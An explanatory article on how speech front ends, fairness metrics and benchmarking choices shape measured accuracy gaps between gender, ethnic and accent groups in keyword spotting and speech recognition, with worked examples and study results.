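# Speaker-group accuracy gaps in keyword spotting and speech recognition, and the effect of sample rate and input features

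## How does a device turn a voice into a keyword or a transcript?

Voice assistants, dictation software and automatic captions rely on keyword spotting, speech recognition or both. Keyword spotting detects a small, fixed set of spoken words in audio, usually on the device itself. Its best-known use is detecting the wake word, the phrase ("Alexa", "Hey Siri") that activates an assistant. Speech recognition transcribes open-ended speech into text. Systems for both tasks make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. The causes may lie in the training recordings, the model, or the front end, which is the processing before the model, where a device measures the sound and then discards most of what it measured.

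### Two tasks with different amounts of evidence

A voice assistant usually runs a keyword spotter continuously on the device and activates a larger recogniser, typically on a server, only after the spotter detects the wake word. Bartoli, Bondini and colleagues (2025) give short delays and privacy as the reasons for this arrangement in *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting*. Streaming all audio to the server would also use more power (Garai and Samui, 2025, *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*). The on-device model therefore has to be tiny. The networks that Bartoli and colleagues compared have between 4,600 and 55,700 parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training.

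*Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting*, a review by López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues (2021), describes the usual design of a keyword spotter. The network takes a segment of audio, often about one second long, and assigns a probability to each keyword and to catch-all classes such as other speech and silence. In the review's example, a spotter for "left" and "right" receives a recording of "left" and assigns that word a probability of 0.8. A final step combines the probabilities over time. Without it, overlapping segments could count one word twice, and segments that do not overlap could split a word so that neither part scores high enough to be detected.

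A speech recogniser has far more words to choose from, 60,000 or more in the open-ended tasks that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. It also has more to go on. Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, processes 30 seconds of audio at a time. Its decoder, the half of the network that produces text, chooses each piece of text $y_i$ using both the audio $X$ and the text it has already produced:

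$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},X)$$

Because the decoder depends on earlier text, it is also a language model and can use context to correct a misrecognized sound. If a speaker's vowel falls somewhere between "lunch" and "launch", the preceding words "we stopped to eat" will probably determine which word the decoder picks. A keyword spotter that receives one isolated word has no context to use, but its task is easier. Jurafsky and Martin count yes-or-no and spoken-digit vocabularies among the tasks that systems have long solved with very high accuracy. The accuracy gap between speaker groups in one task is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap in the other.

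### The front end, step by step

Sound reaches a microphone as rapid changes in air pressure. The device samples the sound by measuring that pressure at regular intervals, and the sample rate is the number of measurements per second. Capturing a wave takes at least two measurements per cycle, one in its positive half and one in its negative half, so a recording can carry frequencies only up to half its sample rate. That limit is 8 kHz for a sample rate of 16 kHz, which is common for microphone speech, and 4 kHz for a sample rate of 8 kHz. The 4 kHz limit matches the band that traditional telephone networks transmit, and engineers call such audio narrowband. According to the phonetics chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025), most of the information in speech is below 10 kHz, so a 16 kHz recording loses a little of it and an 8 kHz recording loses more, including much of the hiss of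 consonants such as *s*.

The device next cuts the samples into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, short enough to treat the speech in each as a steady sound. A new frame typically starts every 10 milliseconds. The software multiplies each frame by a curve, often the Hamming window, that fades it towards zero at both ends, because an abrupt cut would add frequencies that were not in the voice. Later steps blur together any changes within a single frame.

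A Fourier transform then converts each frame from a series of pressures into a list of frequencies, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where the wave is in its cycle). The front end squares the magnitude to get the power and discards the phase, as described in the tutorial *KWS Feature Engineering*.

Human listeners separate low tones well and high tones poorly. The mel scale builds this into the features by converting a frequency $f$ in hertz into units that listeners judge to be equally far apart in pitch:

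$$m(f)=1127\,\ln\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right)$$

A mel filter bank is a set of overlapping triangular bands, spaced evenly on the mel scale. According to *Choice of Mel Filter Bank in Computing MFCC of a Resampled Speech* (2014), three settings define it: the number of filters, the lowest frequency and the highest frequency. With 40 filters between 0 and 8,000 Hz, the formula makes the lowest band about 90 Hz wide and the highest about 1,000 Hz wide. Each band yields a single number, the weighted power inside it, so detail within the band is lost. Far more detail is lost at the top of the range than at the bottom. Jurafsky and Martin justify this by arguing that low frequencies are crucial for telling vowels apart, while the bursts and hisses at higher frequencies matter less for recognition. However, the scale is based on judgements of pitch, not on tests of which frequencies distinguish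 words.

Taking the logarithm of each band's power gives the log-mel features. This step is reversible, so it loses no information, and it turns multiplication into addition. Stepping back from the microphone reduces the power in every band by roughly the same factor. After the logarithm, that factor becomes a constant shift, which the front end can remove by subtracting an average.

Some systems stop there. Others apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes a frame's band powers $E_1,\dots,E_M$ as a sum of cosine waves laid across the bands:

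$$c_n=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log(E_j)\cos\left(\frac{\pi n\,(j-\tfrac{1}{2})}{M}\right)$$

The resulting numbers are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The coefficient $c_0$ follows overall loudness, $c_1$ follows the balance between low and high frequencies, and later coefficients follow increasingly fine ripples across the bands. Designers often keep only the first 10 to 14, which discards the fine ripple. Part of that ripple comes from the speaker's pitch, and *A Review of Deep Learning Techniques for Speech Processing* (2023) lists removing pitch information among the main aims of the method. Jurafsky and Martin describe this separation of pitch as clean. It should be less clean for a high voice, because its frequency components are further apart and produce a coarser ripple, closer to the ones the designer keeps.

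The cosine transform also makes the features nearly uncorrelated, which suited the statistical models that recognisers used before neural networks. Neural networks can exploit the correlations between neighbouring bands, and López-Espejo and colleagues report that log-mel features give them equal or better results. *Deep Representation Learning in Speech Processing* (2020) argues that the transform removes information and destroys the spatial relations in the spectrum, so developers usually omit it. Some small devices still use MFCC, partly because there are fewer MFCC than log-mel features.

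### One second of sound at two sample rates

A one-second clip at 16 kHz contains 16,000 samples. A 25-millisecond frame covers 400 of them, and a new frame starts every 160. Zhang, Suda and colleagues (2017), in *Hello Edge*, a study of keyword spotting on microcontrollers, give the number of frames as

$$T=\frac{L-l}{s}+1$$

where $L$ is the length of the clip, $l$ the length of a frame and $s$ the step between frames. Here that comes to (1,000 − 25)/10 + 1 = 98.5, so 98 complete frames fit. With 40 log-mel values per frame the network receives 3,920 inputs. With 10 MFCC per frame it receives 980, about one for every sixteen of the original samples.

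| Step | At 16 kHz | At 8 kHz | What the step discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 16,000 samples | 8,000 samples | Frequencies above 8 kHz or 4 kHz |
| Framing | 98 frames of 400 samples | 98 frames of 200 samples | Timing of changes within a frame |
| Fourier transform (frames padded to 512 or 256 samples) | 257 power values per frame | 129 power values per frame | Phase |
| 40 mel bands | 3,920 values | 3,920 values | Detail within each band |
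| Logarithm | 3,920 values | 3,920 values | Nothing |
| First 10 MFCC | 980 values | 980 values | Fine ripple across bands, including much of the pitch |

Lowering the sample rate from 16 kHz to 8 kHz changes the frequencies each band covers but not the size of the network's input, because frames last a fixed time and the designer sets the number of bands. At 8 kHz, the same 40 bands cover 0 to 4,000 Hz, and the top band narrows from about 1,000 Hz to about 420 Hz. Halving the sample rate removes half of the frequency range but only about a quarter of the mel range, because 4,000 Hz corresponds to 2,146 mels and 8,000 Hz to 2,840. A designer could instead keep the original bands and drop those above the new limit, which would leave about 30 bands and 2,940 inputs.

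Either way, the network receives different input for the same word. Jurafsky and Martin therefore warn against using different sample rates for training and testing. Developers of a recogniser for telephone speech need to reduce its training recordings to 8 kHz before training.

### How voices differ

Phoneticians describe a voice as a source and a filter. The source is the vibration of the vocal folds in the larynx, and listeners perceive its rate as pitch. Folds that vibrate at 115 Hz also produce harmonics, which are weaker waves at 230 Hz, 345 Hz and so on. The filter is the vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips. It amplifies harmonics near its resonances, or formants, and damps others. Moving the tongue shifts the resonances, so a speaker can produce different vowels at the same pitch.

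On average, women have smaller and lighter vocal folds than men, so their voices are higher. The ratio of female to male pitch is about 1.81, while the ratio of heights is only about 1.09, according to *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism*. Habit also affects pitch. The pitch difference between men and women is larger among Japanese speakers than among Dutch speakers, which *Sexual Identity, Gender-Nonconformity, and Acoustic Speech Characteristics* links to cultural expectations.

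The resonances depend on the length of the vocal tract. A simple model treats the tract as a uniform tube, closed at the larynx and open at the mouth. Its resonances lie at

$$F_i=\frac{(2i-1)\,c}{4L}$$

where $L$ is now the length of the tube and $c$ the speed of sound in it, which *Effect of Formant Frequency Spacing on Perceived Gender in Pre-Pubertal Children's Voices* sets at 35,000 cm per second. Average lengths are about 18 cm in men and 15 cm in women, as *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* reports. The 18 cm tube resonates at roughly 490, 1,460, 2,430 and 3,400 Hz, and the 15 cm tube at roughly 580, 1,750, 2,920 and 4,080 Hz. In the 40-band filter bank of the worked example, the second resonance of the shorter tube lands about two bands higher. The same vowel thus arrives in different positions of the network's input, and the network has to learn both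 patterns.

The fourth resonance of the shorter tube also falls just above the 4 kHz limit of narrowband audio, while that of the longer tube falls below it. This is suggestive at most, because real vocal tracts are not uniform tubes and vowels are identified mainly by their first two resonances. Jurafsky and Martin associate the higher ones more with the individual speaker. Adult vocal tracts also vary widely around the averages, from about 13 to 20 cm according to *On Short-Time Estimation of Vocal Tract Length from Formant Frequencies*, and speakers can shift their resonances by raising the larynx or protruding the lips, as *Gendered speech development in early childhood* describes.

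Speakers with different accents produce different sounds for the same word. Most Americans pronounce the middle consonant of "lotus" as a tap, a quick flick of the tongue, where many British speakers use a full *t*. In much of northern England "bath" has the vowel of "trap", while in the south it has a longer vowel made further back in the mouth. *Exploring British Accents* (2020) models this split with MFCC, which works because accents differ largely in how the vocal tract moves, and MFCC preserve that part of the signal. A front end can strip out much of a speaker's pitch, but it passes these differences in pronunciation on to the model. If the training recordings lacked a pronunciation, the model may not match it to the right word. Jurafsky and Martin note that regional and ethnic dialects can be quite difficult for a recogniser trained only on standard ones.

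### Why small devices keep so little

The microcontroller boards that Zhang and colleagues list have between 8 and 320 kilobytes of working memory, which must hold the network's inputs and intermediate results alongside other software. At two bytes per sample, one second of audio takes 32,000 bytes at 16 kHz, about four times the memory of the smallest board, and 16,000 bytes at 8 kHz. Stored at one byte each, the 3,920 log-mel values would fill nearly half of the smallest board's memory, and the 980 MFCC values about an eighth.

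Small devices also have limited computation and energy. Zhang and colleagues assume that a keyword spotter runs its network ten times a second, and they allow a small device 6 million operations per run. Using fewer features per frame or a longer step between frames reduces the operations in each run. It also reduces the number of stored weights in a fully connected layer, which needs a separate weight for each input, but not in a convolutional layer, which reuses the same few weights across all inputs.

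*Tiny, Always-on and Fragile* (Hutiri, Ding and colleagues, 2022) notes that keyword-spotting benchmarks often use 16 kHz audio, while many devices record at 8 kHz because of hardware limits. Engineers have also adjusted the sample rate to control power consumption. Developers have more freedom in choosing the feature settings, but they have often reused those from earlier work. A 2021 pilot for the same research, *Characterising the Role of Pre-Processing Parameters in Audio-based Embedded Machine Learning* (Toussaint, Mathur and colleagues), lists seven earlier keyword-spotting studies, five of which used the same 25-millisecond frames and 10-millisecond step.

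Some of these reductions have little effect on accuracy. Bartoli and colleagues tested six small networks with 32 or 63 frames per clip and 15 or 30 mel bands. Using fewer frames lowered the F1 score, a measure that penalises both missed words and false detections, in 11 of 12 comparisons; one network's score fell from 91.2% to 86.0%. Using fewer bands did not cause a similar drop, and with 63 frames, five of the six networks scored higher with 15 bands than with 30. López-Espejo and colleagues likewise conclude that accuracy depends little on the number of bands unless the resolution becomes very poor. However, these scores pool every speaker in the test set, so they cannot show whether a reduction that preserves average accuracy affects one group more than another.

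## How is a performance gap between speaker groups measured?

Researchers measure a gap by scoring each speaker group separately and comparing the scores. The choice of measure can change which of two systems looks fairer, and a poorly balanced test set can produce a gap that has little to do with the system.

### Scoring one group

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). Software aligns the recogniser's output with a correct transcript, counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words (S, D and I), and divides by the number of words in the transcript, N:

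$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

If a speaker says "turn on the kitchen lights" and the recogniser produces "turn on chicken lights", the output has one deletion and one substitution in five words, a WER of 40%. A recogniser can also insert any number of extra words, so WER can exceed 100%. The reference transcripts are written by people, who make mistakes too. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, introduced Fair-Speech, a set of voice commands from 593 people in the United States, and estimated from a sample of 200 that its transcripts have an error rate of 1.47%. Transcript errors at that rate matter much more for a recogniser with a WER of 3% than for one with a WER of 30%.

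A wake-word detector can make two kinds of error. In a false rejection, or miss, the speaker says the wake word and the device does not respond. In a false acceptance, or false alarm, the device responds to something else. Developers report each as a percentage of test clips, or report false alarms per hour of audio. Both rates depend on the decision threshold, the score above which the device responds. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses. Both rates are needed to judge a change to a detector. For example, when Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) halved the width of a detector's network in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, false alarms fell from 0.47 to 0.26 per hour, but misses rose from 4.51% to 6.72%.

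The F1 score combines the two kinds of error. With TP for correctly detected wake words, FP for false acceptances and FN for misses,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) also uses TN, the clips that the detector correctly ignored:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

F1 and MCC both have a maximum of 1, and guessing gives an MCC of about 0. Suppose a test contains 100 wake-word clips and 900 others, and a detector misses 10 of the wake words and wrongly responds to 10 of the other clips. It is right 98% of the time, but a detector that never responds is right 90% of the time. The first detector has an F1 of 0.90 and an MCC of 0.89, while the second scores 0 on both (by convention for MCC). Hutiri and colleagues needed a single score for 35 keywords, so they used a multiclass version of MCC. They also tried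 precision, recall, weighted F1 and Cohen's kappa, and found the same trends.

### Comparing the groups

| Measure | Calculation | Value with no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | Higher error rate minus lower error rate | 0 |
| Max-min ratio | Highest group error rate divided by lowest | 1 |
| Predictive disparity | Highest group F1 minus lowest | 0 |
| Reliability bias | Sum over groups of the absolute log ratio of group score to overall score | 0 |

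The absolute difference and the ratio can disagree about whether a gap has grown. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine recognisers on Fair-Speech. Two of them, an older system without a language model and a recent one built on a large language model, gave these word error rates:

| Recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference | Ratio |
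|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 points | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 points | 3.03 |

Both groups do far better with the newer system, and the difference shrinks by almost two thirds. The ratio nearly doubles, though, because errors fall by 89% for White speakers and by 80% for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues call the small ratio of the older system, wav2vec 2.0, "low-accuracy parity" and advise researchers to report each group's error rate alongside any relative measure. That seems right, since the newer system works much better for Black speakers despite its larger ratio. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) found that the ratio even improved for some compressed recognisers while every group's results got worse.

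Percentage gaps also need checking because researchers use different denominators. In one test by Veliche and colleagues, the WER was 10.13% for the worst-served income group and 6.99% for the best-served. They divide the difference by the higher figure and report a gap of 31%. Dividing by the lower figure gives 45%, and dividing by the average for all speakers gives about 35%.

Predictive disparity is the difference between two groups' F1 scores. *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a Spanish wake word. If one group scores 0.990 and another 0.985, the disparity is only 0.005, but the second group's shortfall from a perfect score is 50% larger than the first's.

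F1 also depends on the ratio of wake-word clips to other clips, so it can differ between groups with the same error rates. The detector above misses 10 of 100 wake-word clips and falsely accepts 10 of 900 others, which gives an F1 of 0.90. If a second group recorded 100 wake-word clips but only 90 others, the same error rates would produce one false acceptance and an F1 of 0.94, a disparity of 0.04.

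### Reliability bias and what its values mean

Hutiri and colleagues wanted a measure that counts favouritism and prejudice equally. For each group $i$ they take the natural logarithm of the group's score divided by the score for everyone, and then add up the sizes of the results:

$$\text{bias}_i=\ln\frac{\text{score}_i}{\text{score}_{\text{overall}}}\qquad\qquad \text{reliability bias}=\sum_i\left|\text{bias}_i\right|$$

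The logarithm makes "twice as good as average" and "half as good as average" equally large, with opposite signs.

Suppose men have an MCC of 0.900, women 0.864, and everyone together 0.880. The men's bias is ln(0.900/0.880) = 0.0225 and the women's is ln(0.864/0.880) = −0.0183, so the reliability bias is 0.0408, or 0.041 after rounding. The overall score turns out not to matter here. As long as it lies between the two group scores, it cancels:

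$$\ln\frac{\text{higher}}{\text{overall}}+\ln\frac{\text{overall}}{\text{lower}}=\ln\frac{\text{higher}}{\text{lower}}$$

A reliability bias of 0.041 between two groups therefore means that the higher score is about 4% above the lower one. For small values, multiplying by 100 gives the approximate percentage gap. For larger values, the exact conversion is $e^{x}-1$, so a bias of 0.30 is a gap of 35%.

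The 4% describes the scores, not the number of errors. Scores of 0.950 and 0.912 also give 0.041, but the lower one is 76% further from a perfect score of 1.

The formula has three limitations. The sum drops the signs, so readers need the group scores to tell which group is worse off. It also has one term per group, so a study of ten accents will tend to produce a larger number than a study of two genders, even if the typical gap is the same. Finally, the overall MCC can occasionally fall outside the range of the group MCCs, because it is not their average, and the reliability bias is then larger than ln(higher/lower). In the example above, an overall score of 0.860 would raise the bias to 0.050.

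### What can create or hide a gap

The number of speakers matters more than the number of recordings. People within a group differ, and a handful of them may be unusually easy or hard to recognise. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the number of speakers needed in each group as

$$n>\frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

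where $\delta$ is the gap to detect, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of WER from speaker to speaker, and the two $z$ values set the risks of a false alarm and of overlooking a real gap. For a gap of 10 percentage points and a standard deviation of 15, they arrive at about 35 speakers per group, at 95% confidence and with an 80% chance of detecting the gap. (That figure fits a two-sided test. The one-sided test they describe would need 28.) Because $\delta$ is squared, a gap of 2 points would take nearly 900 speakers per group if speakers varied as much.

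Recording more clips from each person makes that person's score more precise but does not make the group more representative. López and colleagues tested on 575 clips from only 47 speakers, 20 of them women, and describe their results as indicative trends. Hutiri and colleagues trained 3,456 models on each of five datasets. That many models can establish how a design choice affects the speakers in a test set. But all the models for a dataset are tested on the same speakers, so training more of them cannot show whether the gap would be the same for other speakers.

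Speakers who supply many clips can also distort a group's score. If one person supplies 90 clips with a WER of 20% and another supplies 10 with a WER of 5%, the average over clips is 18.5%, while the average over speakers is 12.5%. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging within each speaker first. Veliche and colleagues used a regression that estimates each speaker's error level. In their raw figures for one recogniser, native and non-native English speakers had similar error rates, 4.66% and 4.71%. The regression estimated the error rate of non-native speakers at 0.82 times that of native speakers, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.94.

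Test speakers may also appear in the training data. Hutiri and colleagues split their multilingual recordings by keyword-speaker pair, so the same speaker could appear in training saying one word and in testing saying another. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026), a study of false wake-ups, separates recording sessions but not users, and acknowledges that its result does not measure performance on new people. A group whose speakers appear in both training and test data more often would have an advantage in such a test.

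Recording quality is harder to separate from identity. If one group tends to use cheaper phones, its error rate includes the effect of the microphone. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, lists the recording channel as a possible proxy for demographic group. Adjusting for recording quality can also widen a gap. When Ginjala and colleagues adjusted the Fair-Speech results in their compression study for the level of speech relative to background noise, the max-min ratio between ethnic groups rose by 15% on average. Their noise measure does not capture echo or distortion. If a group does use worse microphones, adjusting for them isolates the effect of the voice but understates the trouble the group's members have in practice.

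Differences in wording raise a similar problem. To make the Fair-Speech dataset, Veliche and colleagues gave participants broad prompts, such as asking how they would search for a song, and the participants made up their own commands. Some of the gap between Black and White speakers in the table above could therefore come from what people said. Herron and colleagues found that the share of words missing from an English dictionary varied little between the larger groups, which makes a big effect of vocabulary less likely, although it is a crude check. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that any gap must come from the sound or the model, but they wrongly describe the recordings as identical sentences.

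In keyword spotting the words are fixed, but one group may have recorded more of the difficult ones. To guard against this, Hutiri and colleagues selected equal numbers of male and female clips for every keyword in their four multilingual datasets before splitting the data for training and testing.

Group labels can be wrong as well. Speakers in those four datasets reported their own gender, but for the fifth, Google Speech Commands, crowd workers labelled each clip as male or female. If they mislabelled 10% of the clips at random in two equally large groups, a true difference of 4 points would be measured as 3.2, because each group would include clips from the other. Mistakes are unlikely to be random, though. Listeners probably mislabel low-voiced women as male more often than other women, which would make the comparison partly one between low and high voices and could shrink or widen the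 measured gap.

### A case study in careful benchmarking

Herron and colleagues tried to explain why published results conflict. Of the 11 studies they cite on gender, four found that recognisers performed worse for women, four found that they performed worse for men, and three found both, depending on the subgroup. Herron and colleagues suspect that the conflict comes from the studies' methods. Differences between recognisers might explain some of it, but most studies find that different recognisers disadvantage the same groups.

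They mainly recommend comparing people who are alike in every recorded respect except the one under study. If a test set includes more men than women with Parkinson's disease, for instance, men will seem harder to recognise. They also advise checking noise and wording, and merging groups that are too small or aren't expected to differ. Voices change little during middle age, so a gap between two middle-aged groups suggests that the data are unbalanced.

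They tested this advice on Fair-Speech with three recognisers, after removing noisy recordings and extreme outliers. The simple comparison showed the warning sign they describe, with a higher WER for speakers aged 31 to 45 than for every other age group. The age gap disappeared when they compared only groups that matched on gender, ethnicity, first language and income. A large gap between men and women also disappeared in matched comparisons, but the ethnic gap remained, with recognition worse than average for Black speakers and better than average for White speakers. Ethnicity also explained the odd result that the systems often recognised non-native speakers better than native ones. Among native English speakers, only Black speakers were consistently harder for the systems to recognise.

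The ethnic result is convincing because it held after matching with all three recognisers. The disappearance of the other gaps is less convincing, because matching on five attributes divides 593 speakers into many small groups, which makes a real difference harder to detect. In some matched groups women had much higher error rates than men, and in others men had much higher error rates than women. Removing outliers is also debatable. An average WER above 100% may reflect a broken recording, but it may also belong to a person whom the system serves exceptionally badly, and a fairness test should not exclude that person without comment. Reporting results with and without outliers would show how much they matter.

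Matching also changes the question from how well the system worked for the men in the dataset, whatever the reason, to which attribute drives the errors.

### From errors to lost time

Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, use the term "temporal taxation" for the extra time that worse-served speakers spend repeating and correcting themselves. In their example, two people both order a pizza by voice, but one takes 30 seconds and the other takes three minutes, a difference that a measure of completed orders would not show.

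In their compression study, Ginjala and colleagues turned the idea into a formula for the seconds of correction per minute of speech:

$$T_g=\text{WER}_g\times C\times w$$

Here $C$ is the time needed to correct one error and $w$ is the number of words spoken per minute. On Fair-Speech, the large version of Whisper had a WER of 9.78% for Black speakers, the highest of any ethnic group, and 3.27% for Asian speakers, the lowest. At about 93 words a minute, the rate their figures imply, the difference is six extra errors a minute. They assume each error takes five seconds to correct, which adds 30 seconds of correction for every minute of speech.

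The five seconds is an assumption. With two seconds the burden would be 12 seconds a minute, with eight it would be 48, and with the 10 to 15 that Choi and Choi assumed it would be 60 to 90. Percentage changes in the gap do not depend on $C$, because it cancels. The formula rescales WER, as Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge, so it has the same weaknesses and adds no evidence about a gap. It also assumes that someone corrects every error and that each correction takes equally long. A wrong "the" may need no correction, while a transcript that repeats one phrase dozens of times may need a complete retake.

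### Measures for wake words

A miss forces the speaker to repeat the wake word, while a false trigger may cause the device to interrupt a conversation or record one that nobody meant to share. F1 gives the two errors equal weight, so when a single threshold applies to everyone, two groups can have similar F1 scores even if one has more misses and the other has more false triggers.

Imagine a detector whose scores for wake words average 4 in group A, and whose scores for other speech average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. In group B all scores are half a point lower. The detector separates wake words from other speech equally well in both groups, but with a shared threshold of 2 the errors differ:

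| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed wake words | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| False acceptances | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Equal error rate, with a separate threshold per group | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| F1, with nine other clips per wake word | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false acceptances are equally common. It shows no gap here because it is measured for each group at a threshold that the device does not use. F1 is higher for group B, even though its members experience almost three times as many misses.

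A more informative test uses the same threshold for everyone and reports misses and false alarms for each group. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) compares detectors by their misses at 0.1 false alarms per hour, and the same method would work for groups of speakers. Kim and colleagues choose their threshold on separate validation data so that the test recordings don't influence it. A curve of misses against false alarms for each group shows more, since a gap at one threshold may shrink at another. *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (2025) plots such curves for different ways of activating an assistant, because the equal error rate describes only one point on the curve.

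MCC is a reasonable choice for the experiments of Hutiri and colleagues because every clip contains one of 35 keywords. Mistaking "yes" for "no" is a miss for one word and a false detection of the other, so the two errors always occur together. But a wake-word detector spends most of its time on audio without the wake word, and a gap in MCC on isolated keywords does not measure how often each group would trigger it by accident. Miss rates are easier to interpret. In the example above, a member of group A has to repeat the wake word about once in 44 attempts, and a member of group B about once in 15.

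## Are women or men recognised less accurately?

Neither women nor men are consistently recognised less accurately. Error rates are higher for women in some tests and for men in others, and the gap can reverse between sets of recordings even with the same recogniser. Researchers can so far explain only part of the pattern.

### Keyword spotting in four languages

The largest test, by Hutiri and colleagues, covered English, German, French and Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda. One of its five datasets was Google Speech Commands, a collection of short English words spoken by volunteers. The other four came from the Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus, which consists of single words cut from sentences that volunteers read aloud for Mozilla's Common Voice project.

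For every dataset, Hutiri and colleagues trained one model for each combination of network, sample rate and feature settings. Both networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The larger had two convolutional layers, and the low-latency CNN had one and needed fewer operations. The sample rates were 8 and 16 kHz. The feature settings combined six numbers of mel bands, six MFCC options (none, or 10 to 14 coefficients), four frame lengths, three frame steps and two window curves:

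$$6\times 6\times 4\times 3\times 2=864$$

With two networks and two sample rates, that makes 3,456 models per dataset and 17,280 in all. Each network learned from batches of 128 clips, half from men and half from women. This balancing mattered most for Google Speech Commands, where women recorded 30% of the training clips.

| Dataset | Training clips from women | Training clips from men | Who the models favoured |
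|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, English | 79,002 | 79,611 | Men |
| Common Voice, German | 34,728 | 34,329 | Men |
| Common Voice, French | 31,127 | 30,276 | Men |
| Common Voice, Kinyarwanda | 20,713 | 21,786 | Women |
| Google Speech Commands | 30% of clips | 70% of clips | Mostly men with the larger CNN, mostly women with the low-latency CNN |

Balanced batches therefore did not remove the gap, and the small remaining differences in the number of clips do not explain it. The German and French sets had slightly more training clips from women, and the Kinyarwanda set had slightly more from men, but in all three the models did better on the gender with fewer clips.

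Hutiri and colleagues balanced the number of clips for each keyword by keeping every clip from the gender with fewer recordings and taking an equally large random sample from the other. However, the women's clips may have come from fewer speakers than the men's, because the published counts are of clips and not speakers. If so, the network had less variety in women's voices to learn from.

The dataset affected reliability bias far more than the engineering choices did. It accounts for about 59% of the variation in bias among the 17,280 models, based on the sums of squares that Hutiri and colleagues report, while the network and the sample rate account for less than 1% each on their own. But the datasets differ in language, speakers, keywords and size, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of these differences reversed the gap in Kinyarwanda. The Kinyarwanda models were also much less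 accurate overall.

There is less evidence for wake words. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of accidental activations of commercial smart speakers, found no noteworthy difference between female and male speech. We can infer little from this about how often the devices miss a wake word that someone does say. López and colleagues tested a Spanish wake word on both sexes, but on too few people to show which sex is recognised less accurately.

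### Early results for speech recognition

The first studies of transcription had conflicting results. In 2005 Martine Adda-Decker and Lori Lamel found that recognisers did better on women's voices in English and French broadcasts and telephone calls. They suggested this was because more of the men on air were non-professional speakers and because women's pronunciation was closer to the standard. In 2017 Rachael Tatman found that YouTube's automatic captions were less accurate for women, but a larger follow-up with Conner Kasten found no gender gap in YouTube's captions or Microsoft's Bing recogniser.

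In *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (2019), Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier summarise these studies and report a test that helps explain the conflict. They trained a recogniser on about 100 hours of French radio and television, in which women made up a third of the speakers and 23% of the speaking time. Its WER on a separate 70 hours averaged 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men.

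They then divided the speakers by role. Each anchor accounted for more than 1% of a programme's turns and more than 1% of its speaking time, while occasional speakers fell below both thresholds. Among occasional speakers, the WER was 49.0% for women and 38.6% for men. Among anchors, the median WER was 21% for both women and men, with no significant gap.

Speaking style made a similar difference. In debates and entertainment shows, where people speak spontaneously, the WER was 61.3% for women and 46.5% for men. In prepared speech, mostly news, the median WER was 18% for women and 21% for men, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for significance.

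Anchors usually speak clearly, which would help any recogniser. The one tested here also adapted to each speaker, and it had more speech from anchors to adapt to. Garnerin and colleagues suggest that, with enough speech, this adaptation made up for the shortage of women in the training data. They propose repeating the test without adaptation, which would show whether they are right.

### Current recognisers on two test sets

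Newer systems make far fewer errors, but the results still conflict. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers on Common Voice 24, a recent release of the volunteer recordings, and on Fair-Speech. The table gives word error rates for five of the recognisers.

| Recogniser | Common Voice 24, women | Common Voice 24, men | Fair-Speech, women | Fair-Speech, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 26.9% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 37.9% |
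| Whisper large-v3 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0% | 10.6% | 3.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 6.8% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 8.6% | 7.7% | 4.6% | 9.1% |

On Common Voice 24, the largest max-min ratio for any recogniser was 1.12, and women had the higher WER where there was a difference. On Fair-Speech, men had the higher WER with all nine recognisers, with ratios from 1.33 to 2.42. Only the two Qwen3 models had ratios above 2.

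Women and men were recognised almost equally accurately on Common Voice, but the English keyword spotters recognised men more accurately on recordings from the same project. The two tests may not include the same speakers, and a large recogniser can use context and is trained on far more data.

Ginjala and colleagues attribute the gap on Fair-Speech to acoustic differences, although the speakers' wording also varied. Veliche and colleagues cite the theory that women tend to speak in a more standard way. Their regression, which did not control for ethnicity, estimated men's error rate at 1.39 times women's (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.53).

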